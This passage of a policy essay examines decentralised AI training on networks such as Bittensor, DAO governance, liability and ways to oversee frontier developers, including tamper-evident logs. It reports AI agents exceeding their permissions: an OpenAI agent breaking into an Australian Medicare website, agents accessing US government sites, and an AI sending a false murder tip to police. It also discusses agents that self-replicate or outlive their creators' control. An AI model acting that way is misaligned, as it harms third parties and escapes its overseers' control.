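That leaves governments, which can compel a company that never volunteered, but they may not be free to impose the members' constitution, at least in the United States. McMullan and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of the documents that set a model's values raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

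## AI that runs on decentralised networks

A community could train a model on its own members' computers instead of asking a company to obey its vote. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is concentrating data, chips and power in a few large companies, and that blockchains could act as a counterweight. Members wouldn't need a company's permission to use their own model. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, there might be no company that a court could order to withdraw it.

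### Training over slow connections

Computers train a language model by predicting the next word or fragment in a text, measuring the error, and adjusting the model's parameters to reduce it. When many computers share the work, they have to keep combining their adjustments. This is quick inside a data centre, where links carry hundreds of gigabits a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at this speed, one full exchange of adjustments for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. Training such a model requires about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years at the same speed.

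Developers reduce the data sent between computers during training by exchanging adjustments to the model less often and making them smaller. The company Covenant AI did both when it trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each participant trained a complete copy of the model for 20 minutes on its own share of the text. The participant then calculated how much each parameter had changed, kept only the 64 largest changes in every 4,096, and rounded those to two bits each. This made the message more than 146 times smaller. The participant carried most of what it had left out over to the next round. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5 per cent of their time on training.

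Anyone could join, but each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that these cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, uses a method that is cheaper to join, in which each computer holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used the same approach to train Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. They split the model into seven stages, with several machines at each, and the software rerouted work when a machine dropped out. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For the same computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a data centre would have.

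Running a finished model takes much less communication than training one. Allen and colleagues note that 16 high-end chips can run a model with 671 billion parameters, while training a large model can take tens of thousands. They think decentralised networks are best suited to work that can wait, such as reviewing documents. Some networks advertise savings of 50 to 85 per cent, but slow connections can make a job take longer, so a low hourly price doesn't always mean a low total cost.

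Cruz's own price comparison has a similar problem. One copy of Orion-100B ran on 16 older A100 chips for about $20 an hour, below the $50 for a Covenant peer. But by Nvidia's published peak speeds, those 16 chips have a little over a quarter of the computing power of the peer's eight B200s, so each calculation could cost more on the A100s.

### How far behind the frontier

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment. This is three times as many as running it, because calculating how to adjust the parameters takes twice as many operations as making the prediction. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of words and fragments in the training text gives a rough estimate of the computation used to train each model.

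| Model | Parameters | Words or fragments of training text | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days to save money, so it had about 700 times less training. It ran on chips that the company had rented in five American data centres, and outsiders could not yet join. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines linked by the internet. Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest model that anyone has finished training this way.

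Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in July 2025. It also estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, training the newest models has taken several thousand times as much computing power as training Covenant-72B.

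Covenant-72B is about as capable as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's model, although it was trained on only about half as much text. Its chat version solved 26.3 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. OpenAI reported about 95 per cent on the same set for its o1 model in 2024. *ImportAI 449* calls Covenant-72B a model "you would've been pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024".

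Decentralised training has been growing about 20-fold a year, and Epoch AI calculated that it would catch up with frontier training in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted that they would, because the networks may not attract enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about 40 times as many as were used to train Covenant-72B but too few for a frontier model even in 2025. Payment might attract more machines. Bitcoin's rewards have drawn in equipment worth about $30 billion, and that much money would pay for a data centre able to train a frontier model by 2025 standards. But those standards are rising, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since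 August 2024.

### Paying for useful work

A network that pays strangers to train a model has to detect people who submit nonsense or copy someone else's work. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, in which a computer called a validator tests the model on a little text before and after applying a peer's changes. The more the changes reduce the model's errors, the higher the peer's score. The validator also checks whether the changes help more with the text it assigned to that peer than with other text. If they don't, the peer probably didn't do its own training, and it gets a negative score.

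In each round, the network combined up to 20 of the best contributions and adjusted their size so that no peer could dominate. Fake identities are less of a problem than in a vote, because someone who poses as a hundred peers still has to submit a hundred useful contributions. The system was still partly centralised, because peers exchanged their changes through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare, which could presumably have interrupted the run by closing those accounts.

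The main score measures only how well the model predicts text, so a contribution that improves prediction would earn just as much if it also made the model more willing to help someone poison people.

### Who controls Bittensor

Gauntlet ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its token, TAO, for AI-related work. Bittensor is divided into subnets, each with an owner who chooses a task, miners who do it, and validators who score the miners. Covenant-72B came from Subnet 3.

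TAO holders have no on-chain vote. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, software upgrades and other privileged changes go through the Triumvirate, a group of three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation. Bittensor's older documentation describes a Senate of 12 large stakeholders, each with more than 2 per cent of all staked tokens, who voted on the Triumvirate's proposals. The developers have since removed the Senate.

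Bittensor plans to replace its current governance process with a longer one, which Taostats' *Decentralized governance* (2026) outlines. Twenty appointed members would make proposals, and two of the Triumvirate's three members would have to approve each one within seven days. The 16 top validators and the owners of the 16 top subnets would then review it. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, warns that this system was not yet running on the main network, and that the review will add no check on the Triumvirate until the reviewing bodies have members. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reports that co-founder Jacob Steeves promised to introduce decentralised governance before the end of 2026. It also reports plans to spread the computers that run the chain among several organisations. In July 2024, the Foundation showed that it could stop the chain when it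 halted transactions after thieves took about $8 million in TAO.

Token holders influence which projects get paid. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, explains that Bittensor now divides new TAO among subnets solely by the average recent price of each subnet's token. Investors can also take over a subnet by committing enough of its tokens for long enough. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) sets the threshold at 18 per cent, which a challenger must reach with a single key.

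A few large holders have much of this influence. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied all 64 subnets then active and found that stake and rewards were both considerably concentrated. Rewards also depended far more on stake than on the quality of the work. The planned review body could have the same problem. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* lists the clustering of stake under single keys among the questions the body's designers had yet to settle.

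In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" and accused Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate and suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). TAO fell 15 per cent within two hours. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in the subnets, which affected their rewards just as anyone else's sale would. He didn't answer the claim about the Triumvirate. Even by his account, a large investor can cut a project's income by selling its tokens, without a vote or a stated reason.

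Subnet 3 then became a contest called Teutonic. Miners try to improve on the current best model, and the leader collects all the subnet's rewards, as TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* explains. Steeves promised a model with a trillion parameters. The contest that ended in August produced one with 10 billion, after 2,163 challenges and 203 changes of leader, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

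Teutonic also ranks models by how well they predict text. A subnet's owner could add a safety test to the scoring, but Bittensor has no process for members to decide questions such as whether a model should give medical advice. Its investors and key holders decide who gets paid and what software the network runs, and these decisions have little to do with how the models behave.

### Inspection, censorship and recall

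A company that controls the only good model can quietly change its answers, cut off a customer, or obey a government that wants the model to avoid certain political questions. Covenant-72B offers an alternative because its weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without permission. Versions saved during training are also public, which lets researchers study how the model developed. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through peer-to-peer file sharing and promises that they "can never be taken down". A file disappears from the network once nobody is sharing it, but a censor would have to find everyone who has a copy to remove it.

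These benefits come from publishing the weights, which a company can also do with a model it trained in one data centre. Decentralised training can make a model harder to inspect. Avraham and colleagues want to build models whose full weights no participant can extract, so that the contributors keep the commercial value. Outsiders couldn't examine such a model, but its contributors could withdraw it. The model would be lost if all the machines holding one of the seven stages stopped and nobody had saved a copy. Pluralis-8B still had central points of control, because the company ran the services that saved the model's progress, and a single gatekeeper admitted new machines.

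Covenant-72B's weights are public, so nobody can recall the model. If a company finds that its hosted chatbot helps people make poisons, it can restrict the chatbot for every user at once. If Covenant-72B had the same problem, Covenant AI could only publish a safer version and ask people to switch, and those who wanted to make poisons would keep the old one. Once a model's weights are public, safety regulators as well as censors are unable to remove it, and no voting rule can change that.

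### Agents with their own money

An AI agent could in principle earn cryptocurrency, rent computers with it, and keep running after its creator lost control of it. Blockchains make this easier because the agent can open an account without giving a name or using a bank. If isolated hardware holds the key to the account, even the creator may be unable to take the money back. But whoever runs the agent's computer can still switch it off, so the agent is hard to stop only if it can keep finding and paying other hosts.

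Andy Ayrey's chatbot Truth Terminal is the best-known AI agent with its own money. It became famous in 2024 when a joke cryptocurrency it promoted made its holdings worth millions of dollars. Ayrey controlled the wallet, so he could intervene.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out the individual steps needed to copy themselves and stay active. In December 2025 it reported that success on these tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent, but judged that a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. Models have improved a good deal since then, so that judgement may be out of date.

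Money is a further obstacle. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour, an agent that needed a server with eight B200 chips all the time would have to earn about $438,000 a year. A smaller model would cost less to run, but the agent would probably also earn less. The agent could instead pay an AI company for each use of its model, but the company could then close the agent's account.

### Who answers for software without an owner

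Courts have generally looked for the people behind a DAO. In 2023 a federal court in California ruled that an American regulator could sue Ooki DAO, which ran an unregistered trading service, as an association of its members. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, and the judge ordered it to pay about $644,000 and shut down its website. In 2024 another federal judge in California allowed an investor to sue Lido DAO as a general partnership, along with three investment firms that had allegedly helped to run it. Each partner in a general partnership can be liable for all its debts, so people who vote in a DAO that trains AI could be risking their own savings.

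Wyoming passed a law in 2024 that lets a DAO register as a type of non-profit association. The association can be sued in its own name, and its members are usually not liable for its debts. This gives victims a clear defendant, but they may recover nothing if the treasury is empty.

The Tornado Cash cases show what can happen when nobody can control the software. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and its developers had given up the power to change the main ones. In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using it because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it, but the contracts kept running. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because the sanctions law covers property, and a contract can't be owned if nobody can change it or stop others from using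 it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Governments could still prosecute the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison in May 2024 for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

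Published weights resemble those contracts, since their creator can't alter or withdraw other people's copies. Prosecutors could still pursue people who run a service around the weights and profit from it, as they pursued Storm, and courts could order the owners of known computers to stop. Punishing the developers wouldn't remove the copies, and might be impossible if the developers were anonymous. An agent that outlived its creator would be even harder to deal with, because it can't be imprisoned and a fine would have little effect if no court could seize its money.

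### Whether spreading control makes AI safer

Spreading control of AI helps most against abuse by the powerful. If one government had the only capable AI system, it could use the system to watch its opponents and deny them access. Independent models give those opponents a tool the government can't switch off. But the models have to be capable enough to be useful, and Covenant-72B is years behind the leading ones. The network must also be independent in practice, and Bittensor's three keys would be an obvious target for a government that wanted to control it.

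Spreading control makes misuse harder to prevent. A company can close the account of a customer who keeps asking for help with attacks on hospitals, but nobody can cut off a person running the model at home. For now, decentralised training adds little to this danger, because companies have already published the weights of much stronger models and an attacker would choose one of those. Larger networks could change that. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, but a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could pass the threshold in about 50 days. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training, which has no central point of control, from training that a large company spreads over several of its own data centres, where regulators still have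 a company to deal with. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes the worry that governments will lose track of who has the chips, which are much easier to track in enormous data centres.

Decentralisation could either reduce or increase the harm from accidents. More people can look for flaws in a public model, and if communities use different models, one mistake is less likely to affect everyone. But repairs are slower. Suppose a model recommends dangerous doses of a common drug. A company can correct its hosted version once, for all its users. If 10,000 clinics each run their own copy and 95 per cent of them install the correction, 500 will still be using the faulty version.

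These differences favour spreading control of models that are already well behind the frontier, because an alternative to the big companies is useful there and a malicious user gains little. The most capable models need an operator who can withdraw them quickly and is within a court's jurisdiction, although that operator would also be best placed to abuse them.

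## Could these networks oversee frontier developers and states?

If the most capable models stay with operators who can withdraw them, someone has to oversee those operators. A DAO could in principle do this by voting on what a developer may do with its models. It would also have to find out what the developer did, enforce its decision, and do all this before anyone was harmed.

An incident in Australia shows what such oversight would involve. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later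 told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

### Who would vote

Suppose a DAO had voted beforehand on whether OpenAI could connect such an agent to the internet. Most of the people whose health system the agent broke into would have had no vote. If token holders had decided, people enrolled in Medicare would have had a say only if they owned tokens. Giving one vote to each verified user of the AI system would also have excluded them, because the public had never used this agent.

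A better list of voters would be hard to draw up, because nobody knows beforehand whom a frontier model will affect. The agent, for example, turned to Medicare only after its first target had kept it out. Anyone on Earth might be affected, but World's register, the largest of verified people, covers only about one person in 450.

With token voting, the companies under supervision could also buy the votes. The winning side in Compound's 2024 dispute had 682,191 votes, worth about $33 million at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), about 900 times the value of those votes.

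Supporters of a global vote can answer that the present arrangement is worse. Austin cites one poll in which 57 per cent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI, and another in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. People outside the United States can't vote against the officials who now make the decisions. These are good arguments for giving more people a say, but they don't show that owning a token or a verified account is the right qualification for voting. A company could also present a favourable vote by a small, self-selected electorate as the world's consent.

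Choosing people by lottery avoids both problems. Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity. Nobody could buy a seat, but small countries might object that they could end up without one. If the assembly had 1,000 members drawn at random from the world's 8.2 billion people, about 175 each would come from India and China, and about 42 from the United States. Finland, with 5.6 million people, would have a roughly even chance of having no member.

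An assembly still needs somebody to act on its conclusions. The Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, which recommended legalising abortion in 2017. Parliament put the question to a referendum the next year, and two-thirds of voters agreed. There is no world parliament to do the same for AI. A global assembly would therefore have no more legal power than a DAO, but it would have a much better claim to speak for people who own no tokens.

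### What outsiders can see

OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", records that only the company had. A blockchain contains only what people enter in it, so if OpenAI had been reporting its incidents on one, it would not have shown the break-in during the weeks before the discovery. The company was slow to publish the case even after the discovery. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI left the case off a list of incidents that it released days after telling the Australian government about the break-in.

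Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without the company's help, because an agent that breaks into a computer may leave traces there. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and that OpenAI hadn't noticed. A smart contract could encourage such work by paying a reward for each confirmed intrusion, even to anonymous researchers. People would still have to confirm that the intrusion was real and that the company's agent was responsible.

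A company could also post a daily hash of its agents' activity records on a blockchain without revealing their contents. If OpenAI had done this in June and later handed over the records, Australian investigators could have checked in September that nobody had edited them since the hashes were posted. That would have made the evidence more reliable, but it wouldn't have prompted anyone to look for the break-in sooner.

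Evaluators inside a company can look for problems that it hasn't thought to report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), wants the law to require embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. OpenAI has made a similar promise. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the lab engages them and sets the risk thresholds they judge it against.

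One remedy is to build up expertise elsewhere. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, worries that governments will depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them, and takes the internet as a model. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, separate teams formed in different countries and industries to deal with such incidents. In 1990 they set up a forum, FIRST, to share what they learned. AI institutes could work the same way, with common test methods, accreditation and controlled access to models, so that a result from Nairobi could be compared with one from London.

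This proposal is also decentralised, but it relies on institutions with expert staff instead of token holders. Its weak point is access to the models. The incident teams of the 1990s could examine their own networks, while an institute in Nairobi would have to ask an American company to let it test a model. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was.

### Who can make a company stop

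Frontier developers need very large data centres, which are hard to hide, and chips that few companies can make. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Since 2022 the United States has used its influence over these suppliers to restrict what China can buy.

Governments have used similar power against a blockchain. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the network lost more than half its computing power within weeks. The protocol gave miners no protection from the Chinese police, but the network recovered in about six months, largely because miners moved their machines abroad. A frontier developer can't move a data centre so easily, so a government has more power over it than China had over miners.

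A government could punish a company for obeying a community's vote. According to Austin, President Trump threatened frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The companies describe antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. If they all put deposits into a smart contract that penalised whoever trained models too fast, a court might well treat the arrangement as a cartel.

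On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for four layers of checks on companies, including outside assessment and independent board-level supervision. It also approves regular meetings between the companies to set safety standards, which may ease their antitrust worries. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Görgen points out that the auditors would report to each company's own board, and that no public authority would receive the reports or be able to impose a penalty. Even a modest deposit in a smart contract would be stronger in this respect, because a company that broke its promise could lose money.

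But the government can go beyond the Accord. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The White House then declared that AI companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Whether or not that statement had a firm legal basis, the companies had reason to take it seriously, because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several of them.

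OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because the SEC supervises it, and that no public agency would supervise the new body. The same objection applies to a DAO, which would also have no public agency supervising it.

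Governments elsewhere have less influence over these companies. In September, 22 leaders launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Komaitis says more than 30 countries support. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models reached dangerous levels of capability. Neither the American nor the Chinese government was among the original signatories, although most frontier developers answer to one or the other.

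A network could have direct power over developers if their chips needed its approval to run. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new signed licence. A smart contract could authorise each licence after a vote, or five of nine governments could sign it together, and the data centre's owner couldn't refuse to comply. This is the best hope for automatic enforcement, but governments would first have to make chipmakers build the feature, and it wouldn't affect chips already in use. If token holders controlled the licences, anyone who bought enough votes could shut down a competitor's data centres.

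Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China's AI development, including one on chip security. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every AI law. A court can award damages against a company that never agreed to put down a deposit.

### How fast a vote could act

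A DAO with a two-day delay before voting, a five-day vote and a two-day timelock takes nine days to make and carry out a decision. Major changes can take much longer. Arbitrum DAO's process for amending its constitution took at least 37 days.

Nine days would be fast enough for some decisions about frontier AI. Amodei proposed in November that after training a new frontier model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. This is meant to slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. The company could still release the model to the public during the wait, although a DAO could also vote on a release. In 60 days, evaluators could test the model for five weeks, members could discuss the results for two, and a nine-day vote would finish on day 58.

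*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may extend. A nine-day vote would leave only five days for testing and discussion, so members would have to vote on a model that hardly anyone outside the company had examined.

Companies can tolerate a delay of nine days. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to improve security and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

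Waiting periods may delay AI development less than they seem to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested such periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on one group's assumptions, but the reasoning is sound. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei has written about, a community would need to restrict more than the newest AI model.

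During an incident, nine days is far too long. The Medicare case was slower still, for reasons that had nothing to do with voting.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the Medicare website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
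| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the website had a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute had been told | 92 |

A nine-day vote that started at the break-in would have ended on 28 June. OpenAI apparently took weeks longer to discover what its agent had done, and then another month to tell the agency. Its email to the agency went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Faster voting wouldn't have shortened any of these delays.

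If companies learned to detect break-ins within minutes, voting would become the slow part of the response. A community could avoid this delay by choosing its response in advance. For instance, it could let any one of three named evaluators suspend an agent for 72 hours, and members could vote afterwards on whether to extend the suspension. The evaluators would have much the same powers as a DAO's security council, and people would have just as much reason to bribe them.

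These networks would also need access to the mechanisms for shutting down AI models. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed themselves to such mechanisms for the models they control, even during training and internal use. The companies would keep control of those mechanisms. Between governments, a telephone call is faster than any vote, and the United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

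### What a shared log could add

A more modest use of the technology is to help parties to an agreement check on one another. Landemore and Tang think companies and governments keep racing mainly because none trusts the others to slow down. They compare this to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory based on a parable by Rousseau. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal.

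Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 10 and racing ahead at 4, and gets nothing if it slows down while another company races. It should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that everyone else will. If it has five rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to keep a promise to slow down, that chance is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With ten such rivals it is only 35 per cent, so the company should race, even though they would all be better off if they all slowed down. Good evidence that the others are keeping their promises could change its decision.

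Some of that evidence could go into a tamper-evident log, a shared list that nobody can alter without the others finding out. Developers would enter a fingerprint of each frontier model when they finished training it. States would enter inventories of their AI chips, and evaluators would enter test results. If a company later said it had tested a model before using it for research, the other parties could check when the test results were entered. An evaluator under pressure couldn't secretly replace a bad result with a better one.

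States would want to keep their inventories secret. They could enter only a hash and show the inventory to inspectors, who would check that the two matched. Each state would have to add a long random number to its inventory before hashing it. If it hashed only the number of chips, a rival could hash every number from one to ten million in a few seconds and see which one matched.

Committing to a list in advance makes inspections much more useful. Suppose a state declares the serial numbers of 100,000 chips but has moved 2,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see 150 chips chosen at random, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. The state can't remove the missing chips from its list when the inspectors arrive, because the list would no longer match the hash.

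The sample won't include chips that the state never declared. To find those, inspectors would have to compare what a factory shipped with what its customers declared, which would require manufacturers to log their sales as well. Smugglers could still hide some chips by reselling them through shell companies. The model fingerprints would have a similar gap, since a developer could leave a model out.

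The Paris Declaration comes closest to such a log so far. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared repository that the public can read. The declaration doesn't require the repository to be tamper-evident, but adding that would take little work. Participation is a bigger problem. The leaders of nine countries signed, but the leaders of the United States and China did not, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI.

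### Whether the log needs a blockchain

Tamper-evident records are older than blockchains. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing a hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times* every week. To backdate a document, a forger would have had to change copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

The web relies on a more elaborate version. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, in which companies that issue certificates record them in public logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Google and a few other organisations run these logs on ordinary servers.

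The operator of such a transparency log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left. It signs and publishes this final hash. Changing any entry would change the final hash. To prove that a particular entry is among a million others, the operator needs to supply only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

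A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to Washington and the other to Beijing. Each would look consistent by itself, but their final hashes would differ, so the governments would discover the deception as soon as they compared hashes. Ten governments could do this by email every morning. If the operator refused an entry, the party that sent it could submit it to a second log run by someone else.

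Parties who don't want to rely on an outside operator could run a ledger themselves. Each would keep a copy, and an entry would count once enough of them had signed it. In a common design, a ledger with ten members needs seven signatures per entry and works as long as no more than three members cheat or drop out. This wouldn't suit an agreement between two countries, because either could block any entry by refusing to sign. Persuading rivals to join may be harder than building the software. IBM and the shipping company Maersk ran TradeLens, a ledger of this kind for world trade, but closed it in 2023 after failing to get the whole industry to cooperate.

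A public blockchain also protects against collusion among all the parties, which these systems do not. If every government in an agreement wanted to hide an embarrassing test result, they could jointly rewrite their own ledger, but they couldn't rewrite Ethereum's. This matters if the log is meant to serve citizens as well as the governments that signed.

The parties could get most of that protection by keeping an ordinary log and posting its final hash (32 bytes) on a public blockchain once a day. The blockchain would store only the hashes, so the log's contents could stay secret. If the parties later rewrote the log, it would no longer match the posted hashes, and anyone who had kept an old copy could prove that it was genuine.

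A transparency log that several rival governments watch, with a daily hash on a public blockchain, would be safe enough for most agreements. Putting every entry on the blockchain would be more complicated, add little and create new problems. If the network split, the parties would have to agree on which chain held the official record. They would also depend on validators who might favour one side. At one point in November 2022, after the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, nearly four in five new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out sanctioned transactions. Those transactions still got into other blocks after a short wait, but that would do little to reassure Chinese negotiators.

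No log can make a party keep submitting entries. Under New START, a treaty that limited nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia gave each long-range missile a unique identification number and exchanged inventories twice a year. Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending the data. A tamper-evident log would have preserved Russia's earlier inventories, but the United States would still have needed other ways to find out what Russia built next.
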